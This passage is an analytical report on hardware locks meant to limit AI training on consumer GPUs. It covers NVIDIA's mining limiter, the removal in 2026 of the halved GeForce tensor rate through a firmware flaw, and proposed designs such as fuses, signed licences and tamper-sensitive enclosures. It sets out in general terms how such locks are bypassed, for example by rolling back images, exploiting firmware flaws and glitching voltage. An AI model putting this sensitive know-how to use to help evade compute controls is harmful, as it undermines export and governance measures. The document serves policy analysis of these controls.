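The lock therefore also depends on the die rejecting every image except the right one. If the die accepts any image, a single edited image without the routine will unlock every card of that model. Signing is best suited to this problem, provided that the signature covers the part of the image that contains the routine. But the die must also check that the image is meant for that model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) explains that NVIDIA has encrypted its BIOS images since the RTX 20 generation, which stopped enthusiasts from editing them but not from loading an existing image from another card. The code that checks signatures can also have flaws, and in 2026 a limit on tensor cores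 failed even though signed firmware enforced it.

The die must reject older images too. NVIDIA sold the RTX 3080 without a limiter for eight months, and if a limited card accepted a BIOS image from that time, its owner could restore full speed. Signing alone does not prevent this, so the die also needs a minimum version number, stored in fuses so that nobody can lower it. Smith suspected NVIDIA of adding such a minimum to the revised RTX 3060. But a minimum set at the factory protects only new cards. If the maker finds a faulty image after the sale, it needs the owner to install an update that raises the minimum, and an owner who wants to use the faulty image will not install it.

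The chip must also fail closed, meaning that it runs slowly unless the routine recognises the workload as permitted. The mining limiter failed open, so the card ran at full speed when the driver lacked the code to recognise mining. The original RTX 3060 also started at full speed and slowed down only later, which suggests that the limiter needed time to recognise the workload. Signing can protect the routine but does not change what the chip does without it. A chip that failed closed would run a new game slowly if the routine did not recognise it, until the maker released an update.

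The routine will probably also need information from the driver, which it must assume is true, because a GPU receives small programs and blocks of data with nothing to show what they are for. The mining limiter also checked whether a monitor was connected and how wide the PCIe link was, but the owner controls both. If the routine relies on the driver to identify the running application, an altered driver can misreport it. The maker can have the card require a signed driver, as NVIDIA apparently did. The signature shows that the driver is genuine, but the driver still gets much of its information from an operating system the owner controls.

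Even with accurate information, the routine must distinguish training from games and other work that multiplies matrices, and signing does not help it do so.

Finally, the maker must not let any version without the lock leave the company. Engineers need such versions to test the hardware at full speed, and the driver of March 2021 contained code from one. Signing doesn't protect against such a leak, because the leaked version works on customers' cards if it carries the maker's own signature. A maker can reduce the risk by signing test versions with a separate key that only its test cards accept, but it then has to make sure nobody signs one with the normal key by mistake.

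### Recognising training

Ethereum was an unusually easy target. Every miner had to run the same published calculation, because the network rejected any other result. The calculation also used the card in an unusual way, fetching data from random places in memory almost constantly, and its speed depended mainly on memory bandwidth. Smith thought it rather easy to tell apart from games and even from other computing, and had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060.

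The limiter targeted Ethereum, so miners could still mine many other currencies at full speed. Some programs mined two currencies at once, using the capacity that the limiter left idle to mine the second. A lock that recognises one kind of work gives users a reason to switch to similar work that it does not cover.

AI developers can vary their calculations much more than miners can, because no network checks the results and any method that produces a good model will do. They can change the size of the matrices, the precision of the numbers and the order of the work. Much of training is also identical to permitted work. The forward pass uses the same operations as a finished model processing a prompt, and upscaling in games also multiplies matrices on the tensor cores. The backward pass and the weight update are specific to training, but they also consist of matrix multiplications and simple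 arithmetic.

A detector could look for patterns over a longer period instead, such as tensor cores that stay busy for days, nearly full VRAM and constant traffic over PCIe. But a computer that answers chatbot requests or runs a scientific simulation may show some of the same patterns. Even if the detector makes a mistake in only one hour of play out of 10,000, it will slow down someone's game 2,000 times a day when ten million people play for two hours each. The maker can require stronger evidence before the lock acts, but that gives developers more room to stay below the threshold.

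The maker could avoid the problem by limiting how much the tensor cores work, whatever the purpose. If upscaling takes 1 millisecond per frame, as in the earlier example, a game at 240 frames per second keeps the tensor cores busy 24% of the time. A cap of 25% would not slow that game but would limit training to a quarter of the tensor cores' capacity. However, it would also slow other AI programs that people run at home, and developers could again keep the slowdown to about threefold by moving work to the card's ordinary arithmetic units. Firmware would still have to enforce the cap, so the cap would depend on the other assumptions too.

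AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in gaming cards, decided against locks; in TechPowerUp's *AMD Confirms it Won't Block any Workloads on its Graphics Cards* (2021), a product manager says the company will not block mining or any other workload. Some of AMD's cards were poor at mining anyway, because they relied on a large cache instead of high memory bandwidth. This design suited games but not Ethereum. The RX 6900 XT, AMD's fastest card at the time, mined at about 54 MH/s, while NVIDIA's RTX 3090 reached up to 120 MH/s.

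The same design would probably not work against training. Ma and colleagues found in simulation that a smaller cache greatly slows a language model when it processes many tokens at once, as it does in training. A large cache would therefore help both games and training.

### Why one break unlocks every card

All cards of a model normally run the same firmware and check it against the same key. Once someone has found a way around the lock on one card, the same method should work on the others, and copying software costs almost nothing. The cost of unlocking each card is roughly

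cost per card = F ÷ N + v

where F is the cost of finding the method, N the number of cards and v the cost of applying it to one card. For the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090, v is at least $430, the price of the new board and the extra memory, plus the labour. For a software method, v is close to zero. If it costs $1 million to find, that comes to $100 per card for a developer with 10,000 cards, and $1 per card if a million people use it.

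The potential gain from removing a lock is also large. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 cards that cost $2,000 each, and a lock keeps them at half speed. Removing it is worth as much as another 10,000 cards, or $20 million, before counting the savings in electricity and space. The developer could afford to pay a team of specialists to work on it for years.

Once a lock is broken, the maker can fix new cards but not necessarily those already sold. A card has no internet connection of its own, so updates reach it through the computer, and the owner can decline them or keep the computer offline. The card also cannot detect that a newer driver exists unless the computer supplies that information. NVIDIA's developer driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected that miners could use it indefinitely.

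Gamers eventually need a new driver for new games, but a mining or training computer can run the same software for years, so the people the lock is meant to stop have the least need to update. A maker could design a lock that expires unless renewed, but a check that comes with the BIOS and never needs renewal doesn't push the owner to update.

### What a weak lock still achieves

A breakable lock can still be useful if breaking it takes long enough or if enough people do not try. The mining limiter held a revised card that mined only Ethereum to about half speed from mid-May to mid-August 2021, and then to no more than about 70% of full speed until May 2022. Over the whole period, the card lost about 35% of its possible output. A similar loss over the same time would be a real handicap for an AI developer, but the developer could make up for it by buying about 50% more cards.

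It is less clear whether the limiter kept miners from buying cards. Miners compared the income from a card with its price, and a card at half speed could still be a good investment. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, models the highest price a miner would pay for a card as proportional to its hash rate and to the price of Ethereum, so halving the hash rate should halve that price. Between June and September 2021, RTX 3080s resold for $1,661 on average. If miners would pay that much for a card at full speed, a limited one was worth about $830 to them, still more than the official price of $699.

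Miners may have valued the cards at less than that. In Wilson's model, the price of a card that miners want most should rise by 1% when Ethereum rises by 1%. The RTX 3080 rose by only 0.22% and the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%, while the RTX 3070 and 3090 showed no significant link to Ethereum's price. So mining influenced prices but did not determine them. Wilson used full-speed hash rates for every card and did not separate limited cards from unlimited ones, so the data cannot be used to measure the limiter's effect. A better test would be to compare the prices of the limited and unlimited versions of the same model on the same day, which is possible because NVIDIA sold both versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti.

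NVIDIA's sales figures are not much clearer. The company said that over 80% of the RTX 30 gaming cards it shipped in one quarter of 2021 had the limiter. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards, though TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it as a sign that most had gone to gamers. In its *Earnings Call Transcript*, NVIDIA calls cryptocurrency's contribution to its gaming revenue "difficult to quantify".

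If the limiter had driven many miners away from gaming cards, some of them would probably have bought NVIDIA's mining cards instead. Sales of mining cards reached $266 million in the same quarter, up from $150 million in the previous one but well below the $400 million NVIDIA had expected. However, the mining cards were not very attractive. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the fastest delivered 0.27 MH/s per watt, compared with 0.44 for an unlimited RTX 3080. At the same power consumption, an RTX 3080 would deliver 0.22 at half speed, slightly less than the mining card, but 0.31 at 70% speed. The August workaround therefore probably removed much of the reason to buy a mining card.

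Miners mostly dismissed the limiter. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* quotes NiceHash as saying the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash makes mining software, so it had an interest in this conclusion. One miner had bought nearly 30 RTX 3060s with the limiter because they were easier to find than other cards. Another had bought cards with the limiter because resellers had taken the ones without it. Both remarks suggest that some buyers preferred cards without the limiter, even though it did not stop these two miners.

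The later fall in prices had other causes. Cards had been getting cheaper since at least the beginning of 2022 and were still getting cheaper in May, when the limiter failed completely. Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti by then earned about $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) attributes the drop in demand to the collapse of cryptocurrency prices and the Merge. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), which tracked eBay sales, also links the fall to the end of Ethereum mining.

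A lock against AI training could work better on some buyers than the mining limiter did. Miners were often individuals who risked little more than their warranty. NVIDIA's driver licence probably already deters some large organisations, and these may prefer to buy data-centre GPUs even if they could easily unlock a gaming card. Casual users may not bother with a workaround that takes effort or could damage the card, although they train few large models. The lock would have the least effect on well-funded developers who cannot legally buy data-centre GPUs, because they would gain the most from unlocking gaming cards.

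## The halved tensor rate on GeForce cards, enforced by signed firmware and restored in 2026

NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards also have an older limit that works without detecting what the card is being used for. Since the RTX 20 generation of 2018, their tensor cores have run one kind of matrix multiplication at half speed. This is the only well-documented limit on AI arithmetic in consumer cards that works below the driver. In October 2026, independent developers published a way to remove it from the RTX 20, 30 and 40 generations.

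### What the limit slows

A tensor core calculates each number in the result of a matrix multiplication by multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding the products to a running total. The inputs usually have 16 bits each, but the total can have either 16 or 32 bits, which is called 16-bit or 32-bit accumulation. NVIDIA's published specifications for its gaming cards list 32-bit accumulation at half the speed of 16-bit accumulation. Its professional cards with the same dies run both at full speed. The table gives the peak rates in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS).

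| Generation | Gaming card | 16-bit accumulation | 32-bit accumulation | Professional card with the same die | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 20 | RTX 2080 Ti | 113.8 | 56.9 | RTX 6000 | 130.5 |
| RTX 30 | RTX 3090 Ti | 160 | 80 | RTX A6000 | 154.8 |
| RTX 40 | RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada | 364.2 |
| RTX 50 | RTX 5090 | 419 | 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 503.8 |

The L40, a data-centre card, may have had the same limit as the GeForce cards. It uses the RTX 4090's die with more active cores, yet NVIDIA lists it at only 181 TFLOPS for 16-bit inputs.

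Training needs the 32-bit total because small additions to a large 16-bit total can disappear. The common FP16 format keeps 11 binary digits, so above 2,048 it can store only every second whole number. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to an FP16 total, the total stops at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. A 32-bit total keeps 24 digits and would not stop until about 16.8 million. In a language model, one total can add up 8,192 or more products, many of them tiny, and errors in the gradients affect every later step. Clubic's *Votre GeForce RTX est peut-être plus performante en IA* describes 32-bit accumulation as a way to preserve precision. A developer who helped remove the limit, quoted in *Modder Unlocks AI Tensor Core Limits On Older NVIDIA RTX*, says that nearly all AI training uses it.

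Developers could try to avoid the slow mode by adding up short runs of products at 16 bits and combining the results at 32 bits. But many train with BF16, another 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values with fewer digits. NVIDIA lists no 16-bit accumulation for BF16, so BF16 always runs at the halved rate on a GeForce card.

The limit hardly affects games. According to Infobae's *Modders duplican el rendimiento de IA de placas de video Nvidia* (2026), current game engines do not use the operations that the limit slows. Games do use tensor cores for upscaling, but the output has only 8 or 10 bits per colour, so one of the full-speed modes is probably precise enough for the upscaling model. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 20, 30 und 40* also reports that removing the limit leaves gaming performance unchanged. Hardwareluxx thought that DLSS 5, NVIDIA's newest AI rendering feature, might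 run faster, but could not test this.

The limit is therefore well targeted, but developers can get around it by using lower-precision numbers. NVIDIA lists the RTX 5090 at 1,676 TFLOPS for 4-bit inputs with 32-bit accumulation, eight times its 16-bit rate. For the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA's listed rate rises only fourfold, from 503.8 TFLOPS at 16 bits to 2,015 TFLOPS at 4 bits. This difference means the halving does not apply at 4 bits, the precision used in one of the RTX 5090 training experiments described earlier.

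The limit has no effect on export controls either. The RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 (330.3 × 16) is already based on the full tensor rate, so removing the limit does not change it.

### Why it was harder to remove than a check in the video BIOS

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* explains that the halved rate depends on a setting inside the GPU die that the host computer cannot normally change. Signed firmware on one of the die's controllers protects this setting, so an owner could not change it by altering the driver.

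The design also avoids most of the assumptions that a training check in the video BIOS would require. It slows one operation all the time, so it cannot misclassify a game as training and does not rely on the driver to report what is running. It also fails closed, because the card returns to half speed whenever it loses power.

But the design was still secure only if the firmware guarding the setting had no exploitable mistakes. Owners were able to change the setting through a memory-safety flaw (an error in how a program handles its own memory) in firmware the chip trusted.

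A June 2026 paper first disclosed the flaw, on one of NVIDIA's mining cards. Four months later, developers had applied the same work to three generations of gaming cards. People interested in old mining cards had therefore already done much of the work of finding the method. Reusing firmware across products saves a maker work, but a flaw in the least important product can then expose the others.

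Infobae writes that NVIDIA had never acknowledged the limit, but NVIDIA's specifications list both rates. According to Comptoir Hardware's *Des moddeurs lèvent une limitation des Tensor Cores sur les GeForce RTX* (26 October 2026), the company has not explained why they differ. It does not seem to have replied publicly or released a fix by early December. As with the mining limiter, a fix would not necessarily protect cards already sold.

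Removing the limit has become easier. A later report by Tom's Hardware describes a version of the procedure that works on Windows as well as Linux, and on laptops as well as desktops. Its developer measured a 65% gain in 16-bit arithmetic speed on a laptop RTX 4060. Owners still have to repeat the procedure after every power-off, and it still does not work on RTX 50 cards.

### What owners measured

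In a test that only repeated the limited operation, an RTX 4090's throughput rose from 165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS. Multiplying whole matrices gained less because the card also has to fetch the inputs and stay within its power limit. The table shows the gains in such tests that Tom's Hardware collected in October 2026.

| Card | Inputs | Gain | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | FP16 | 12–34% | One owner, at 450 watts |
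| RTX 4090 | BF16 | Up to 20% | The same owner |
| RTX 4070 Ti | FP16 | 80% | One card |
| RTX 3090 Ti | FP16 | 35% | One owner, at 450 watts |
| RTX 3090 Ti | BF16 | 80% | The same owner |
| RTX 3090 | BF16 | 25–67% | Several owners, the lowest at 225 watts |
| RTX 3080, 10 GB | BF16 | 70–73% | One report |
| RTX 3070 | BF16 | 73–81% | Several reports |
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16 | 36–77% | Several cards and methods |

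Nearly all of these are single-owner reports, and the owners used different software, matrix sizes and power limits, so the ranking of the cards is uncertain. Some of the RTX 2080 Tis also had the 22-gigabyte memory upgrade, which means their owners had undone two of NVIDIA's limits on the same card.

Power explains part of the gap. Tensor cores that do twice as much work per clock cycle draw more electricity, and once the card reaches its power limit, it lowers its clock speed. The RTX 4090 and the RTX 3090 Ti both have a limit of 450 watts, but the RTX 4090's full tensor rate is about twice as high, so it has about half as much power for each operation. Its newer manufacturing process makes up for some of this. The RTX 3090 results also suggest that power limits the gain, since the smallest gain came from cards that their owner had capped at 225 watts instead of the usual 350.

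Memory bandwidth could also hold back the RTX 4090, but power probably matters more. The RTX 4090 has the same bandwidth as the RTX 3090 Ti, 1,008 gigabytes per second, so at full speed it must perform about 330 operations on every byte it fetches, compared with 160 on the older card. The RTX 4070 Ti needs almost as many, about 320, and still gained 80%, and it has about 30% more power per operation than the RTX 4090. The difference in gains could also come from how the two testers measured them.

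Bandwidth cannot explain the difference between the two RTX 3090 Ti results either, because FP16 and BF16 numbers are the same size. A possible explanation is that FP16 uses more power. Multiplying two FP16 numbers involves 11 binary digits from each, which takes 121 single-digit products, while BF16 involves 8 digits from each and takes only 64.

Text generation is more clearly limited by memory speed. To produce one token for a single user, an RTX 4090 running a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits has to read all 14 gigabytes of them, which takes about 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds even at the halved rate, so doubling its speed saves almost no time. This matches the tests on RTX 30 cards, where token generation speed stayed about the same while prompt processing became 14 to 36% faster.

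Infobae also reports that image generation became 56 to 59% faster. Tom's Hardware gives the same range for matrix tests on a memory-upgraded RTX 3080, so one of them may have mislabelled the figure.

### What the removal could mean for training

None of the published tests measures a training run. Prompt processing is the closest, since it uses the same operations as the forward pass. A simple formula gives a rough idea of what to expect:

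speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ g)

Here f is the share of a training step that the card spends on the limited multiplications, and g is the factor by which they speed up. If f is 80% and g is 1.8, as on several RTX 30 cards, training runs 1.55 times as fast. If g is only 1.2, training runs 1.15 times as fast.

A whole training step cannot speed up by more than its multiplications do. If the one RTX 4090 owner's FP16 results are typical, a developer with 10,000 of these cards would gain the equivalent of at most 1,200 to 3,400 more. That is useful, but much less than the doubling in peak rate.

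The gain would shrink further when a model is too large for VRAM or the links between cards are slow. Gaming cards already perform poorly in these cases, and faster tensor cores would spend more of their time waiting for data.

Some of the developers warn that the procedure can crash the computer, corrupt data or damage the card, although Hardwareluxx considers damage impossible. A hobbyist can restart after a crash, but in ordinary training on thousands of cards, one failure can stop all of them.

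The removal might also affect gamers indirectly. Comptoir Hardware mentioned fears that AI users will now buy up older GeForce cards, which are already scarce. Hardwareluxx thought it too early to say whether prices for used cards would change.

### A setting compared with a missing circuit

Owners could restore the full rate only because the circuits for it were already on the die. The professional cards in the first table had long been evidence of this, and the tests confirmed it. In measurements published by Comptoir Hardware, each group of cores in an RTX 2080 Ti performed 512 operations per clock cycle with 32-bit accumulation before the change and 1,022 afterwards. The rate with 16-bit accumulation stayed at 1,022.

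NVIDIA says the RTX 4090's die does not support NVLink, so even someone with complete control over the firmware could not switch it on. A flaw in trusted firmware can defeat only limits imposed by settings, such as the halved tensor rate.

A manufacturer still has good reason to limit the rate with a setting rather than by leaving out circuits. NVIDIA uses the same die in the RTX 4090 and the professional RTX 6000 Ada. To leave the full-speed circuits off its gaming cards, it would have to design and manufacture a second large die or give up the full rate on the professional card. With a setting, it can make one die and decide later which product each copy goes into. If the designers had planned for it, a fuse that physically fixed the rate at half would have kept that advantage, and firmware could not have reversed it.

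The limit lasted about eight years from the launch of the RTX 20 cards, far longer than the mining limiter. For much of that time few people had a strong reason to attack it, so its long life doesn't show how well it resisted attack. Miners lost income every day their cards ran at half speed, but running language models at home became popular only years after the RTX 20 cards went on sale. The roughly four years the limit lasted on the RTX 40 generation are a fairer guide to how long a similar one might last today.

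RTX 50 cards still run at the halved rate. One of the developers calls them out of scope for this method, and nobody seems to have explained publicly what is different about them. The RTX PRO 6000 runs the same die at full speed, so the RTX 5090 probably has the circuits too, and another flaw could make them usable. It may also be that NVIDIA sets the rate more permanently on some cards. Tom's Hardware notes that an unusual 20-gigabyte RTX 3080 Ti stayed at half speed when its owner tried the method, although the method worked on other cards with the same die.

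## Designs for stronger locks, judged by who would attack them

In 2026, a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware let owners remove the limit that halved their cards' tensor rate. Researchers have proposed stronger locks that should hold even when the owner can take the card apart, but they designed most of these for data-centre GPUs. Whether such a lock would work on a gaming card depends on who attacks it and what home users would tolerate.

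### Who the attackers are

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier is companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting rule, and they mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the licence check. The middle tier is well-funded groups outside government. They can also attack the chip physically, for instance by measuring its power use to learn a secret, or by disturbing its supply voltage so that a check gives the wrong result. The top tier is states, which have laboratories that can rewire a single chip. Even a state could hardly afford to do this to thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more that it would plant a weakness in every chip of a production run during design or manufacture.

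Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues' scale runs from those who spend little and want to avoid discovery to those who spend a lot and don't care who finds out. A developer in China with smuggled cards is out of reach of US courts, so it can attack a lock openly even if its budget is small.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs against a secret project that has $1 billion and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 per chip. That is far more than anyone would spend to unlock a gaming card. Removing a lock that halves the speed of a $2,000 card is worth only about $2,000, so a physical attack that costs $5,000 per card could pay off on an expensive data-centre GPU but not on the gaming card, unless the developer can't get more cards at any price. A card's low price doesn't protect it against a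 software flaw, because someone has to find the flaw only once.

### Circuits left out or disabled by fuse

The simplest design leaves a circuit off the die or disconnects it with a fuse, so it needs no keys and no licence that could lapse. Nobody can add a missing circuit to a finished chip, but an attacker could in principle bypass a fuse by reconnecting circuits inside the die.

Laboratories make such edits with a focused ion beam, which removes or deposits material at a chosen point. Petrie notes that the newest chips have features too small for most common ion beams, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that the equipment is getting cheaper. A chipmaker can create more work for an attacker by spreading the fuses over the die. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) suggest that a chip could disable itself using thousands or millions of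 antifuses, which start out disconnected and connect permanently when the chip applies a high voltage. A factory could use the same parts to set a permanent limit. The paper leaves open whether an automated ion beam could repair antifuses quickly.

Makers already use both methods, so this design needs the least development, but it is also the least flexible. For gaming cards, the most promising cut is a cap on outgoing PCIe data. A small circuit that counts the bytes leaving the die could enforce it, although nobody seems to have published a design for one. Laptop chips often return finished frames over PCIe, so the maker would have to give them a looser cap, and developers could buy laptop chips instead. If better compression later made the desktop cap too generous, the maker could not tighten it on cards already sold.

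### Licences checked by firmware

A licence lets the authority behind a lock change its mind after the sale. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a maker could add to existing data-centre GPUs with a firmware update:

1. At power-on, the chip checks that the maker signed the firmware and that the version is not older than a minimum stored on the chip.
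2. The firmware looks for a licence, a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles. It checks the regulator's signature on the file.
3. If the licence's serial number is higher than that of the last one used, the firmware records the new number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it stops computing until it receives another licence.

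The chip needs only the regulator's public key, which is part of the signed firmware, and holds no secret key. The regulator keeps the private key that signs licences, and the maker keeps the one that signs firmware. A thief with either private key could unlock every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence lapses drops to 1% of its performance instead of stopping completely. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the basic idea works commercially. But Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the lock than an AI developer under export controls would.

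Petrie thought a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. The firmware would be simpler than the mining limiter because it wouldn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. But nobody seems to have released such a system for GPUs. Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D" on a four-step scale of readiness (currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, speculative).

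The most obvious risk is again a flaw in firmware that the maker has signed, which an attacker may be able to exploit without touching the hardware. The most common physical attack, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is to disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check. Chips can defend against this, for example by repeating the check, but not all do.

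### Thousands of locks on one die

Petrie later proposed removing the single point of failure by building the licence check into the circuits themselves. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the die, each controlling something the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. If even a few blocks don't work, the chip produces wrong results.

Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so the owner can't use the licence twice. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then reduces the allowance with each operation. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls.

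The authority's public key is part of the circuit's physical pattern, so no firmware update can replace it, and the chip holds no secret to steal. But nobody can change the public key if the matching private key leaks. If the authority loses the private key, every chip that depends on it stops working permanently. Petrie recommends backing up the private key in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

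Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check the signature. Ten thousand blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. Even if each block needed four times as many transistors, the blocks would use only 2% of those on an H100. They would use 8% of those on a mid-range gaming chip with 20 billion transistors, so a maker would probably put fewer blocks on that chip.

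An attacker with an ion beam would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. With 10,000 blocks, that means more than 5,000 edits per chip. Even at $1 per edit, unlocking a $2,000 card would cost over $5,000.

Having many blocks helps much less against a design mistake, because every copy of a block contains the mistake and the maker can't patch a circuit. Depending on the mistake, attackers could forge licences for all the chips, or honest owners' chips could reject real licences. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography and instead compare secret bits stored on the chip with bits in the licence. The scheme is still only a design, and Ansari again rates it as requiring R&D.

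### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) says there should be no practical way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the GPU and everything outside. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can apply detailed rules, such as a maximum amount of computation for one model. The owner might have to install an update every three months, signed by an agreed group such as several governments. If the owner doesn't, the processor blocks the GPU or falls back to a basic set of rules, which could still allow small clusters with slow outside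 links, much like a fixed set.

Unlike the security blocks, a guarantee processor holds a secret, the private key it uses to sign statements about what the GPU has done. An enclosure around the processor and the GPU protects this key. Sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires in the enclosure wall, detect attempts to get in, and a battery keeps them running when the device has no power. If they detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and can also burn fuses that disable the GPU. An attacker has to get through the wall without setting off the sensors, or stop the response before it finishes, and then do the same on every other device.

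Enclosures of this kind exist for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the relevant US standard. They know of no public break of any of them, but think states can probably defeat even the best.

A GPU enclosure also has to let out much more heat. The 2024 flexHEG report calculates that a chip giving off 700 watts through two centimetres of copper would be 42 degrees Celsius hotter than the outside surface. A fast gaming card has to shed 450 to 600 watts inside a home computer.

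Putting the lock on a separate chip creates another weakness, because someone could obtain GPUs before the maker encloses them. Chinese workshops already move RTX 4090 dies to new boards, and a die that worked on a board without a guarantee processor would be free of the lock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components check each other's identity and stop working if they are put in a new combination. Pairing would also prevent an honest repair shop from moving a working die from a broken board to a new one.

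The 2024 report's team was building a prototype from standard parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, but didn't intend it to meet the full security requirements. Ansari rates flexHEG as requiring R&D and notes that nobody has published how much performance a GPU would lose if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. A tamper-evident device can be opened, but an inspector will quickly notice. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do. Under Ansari's proposal, a lock should cost companies and private groups more to break than to obey, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces.

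This works only if someone inspects the cards. An inspector can visit a data centre and compare its GPUs with a list, but gaming cards are in bedrooms and small offices. Inspecting even 1% of 100 million cards each year would take a million visits. A broken seal would also prove little, because people open gaming cards to clean them or fit a better cooler. Inspectors could concentrate on large collections of gaming cards, but they would have to find them first, and a developer in a country that doesn't cooperate could refuse them entry.

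A lock on a gaming card therefore has to stop the attacker by itself. The table applies Ansari's tiers to the four designs on that basis. Its middle columns are rough judgements because nobody has attacked a finished version of the last three designs.

| Design | Company looking for software flaws | Well-funded private group | State | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit left out or cut off by fuses | Holds | Could perhaps repair a few chips with few fuses | Could repair more, or make its own chips | Already in use |
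| Licences checked by firmware | Fails if the firmware has a flaw | Can also attack the voltage | Probably fails | Requires R&D |
| Thousands of security blocks | Holds unless the blocks share a flaw | Needs thousands of edits per chip | Could plant a weakness in manufacturing | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Holds unless the processor's firmware has a flaw | Has to defeat every enclosure separately | Can probably open one, at unknown cost | Requires R&D |

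### What the owner of a gaming card would notice

Fuses and firmware add almost nothing to the price of a card. Security blocks take up little of the die but would complicate its design. An enclosure is harder to afford. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a price increase of 1 to 2% is acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support. On a $300 card, 2% is $6, which would have to pay for the enclosure's second processor, sensors, battery and sealed case.

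False alarms would add to the cost. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly detected a break-in each year, false alarms would disable 10,000 of every 100 million cards annually. The rate might be higher for gaming cards than for data-centre GPUs, which stay in one place at a controlled temperature, because people drop gaming cards, post them and leave them in cold garages.

**Offline use.** Under the firmware design, a GPU loses whatever remains of its licence when the power goes off. A data-centre GPU can run for weeks without a restart, but many people turn off their home computers every night. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about 111 hours at 2.5 billion cycles per second, and someone who plays for two hours and then shuts down would lose most of it.

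The safest place to record each used licence is one-time memory on the chip, and Petrie guesses that a GPU might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If every licence uses one bit, 300 bits would last less than a year of daily play. Alternatively, the card could request a new licence at every start, which normally means being online.

The random-number version of the security blocks also needs an exchange with the authority every time the card starts. With 10,000 blocks, the card would send about 160 kilobytes, which a home connection can easily handle, but a player without internet access couldn't use the card. Petrie describes a variant that replaces the random number with a counter, which needs about 2,000 one-time bits per block for five years of daily licences. Because the authority would know the next number, it could issue licences in advance, but this would also let a developer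 stockpile them.

Data-centre GPUs mostly belong to large companies, so a regulator deciding who gets a licence can ask each one what it plans to do, but gaming cards have millions of owners. If the regulator gave a licence to anyone who asked, a developer with 10,000 cards could ask 10,000 times. If it checked identities to prevent this, people would have to register to play games.

The maker could instead let games run without a licence and require one only for fast outgoing transfers or the full tensor rate. A lapsed licence would then return the card to gaming mode, and most owners would never notice the lock. But if gamers never need a function, a fuse can disable it more simply and securely. A licence is worth the trouble only if enough buyers, such as video editors or university researchers, have a good reason to unlock the card later.

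A fuse doesn't affect a card's resale, but a licence can, even if it is tied to the card rather than the owner. A second-hand buyer can't tell whether the authority will renew the licence, and depends on it still running the service years later. An enclosure's battery is also a problem. In the 2024 flexHEG design, the device treats a flat battery as tampering, so a card stored for too long could destroy itself.

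An owner can block any shutdown command sent to a chip, so Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch. Whoever issues the licences can therefore disable cards by not renewing them. If one government held that power, a trade dispute could leave another country's computers without graphics. A criminal who destroyed the keys needed to issue licences could do similar damage.

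Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse. They would require several states to approve any rule, and would permanently guarantee some uses in basic rules they compare to a "bill of rights". Such a guarantee is hard to write, because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction that closes a loophole. Ansari rates remote disablement as needing R&D on the technical side, but as politically speculative because countries that import their chips are likely to object.

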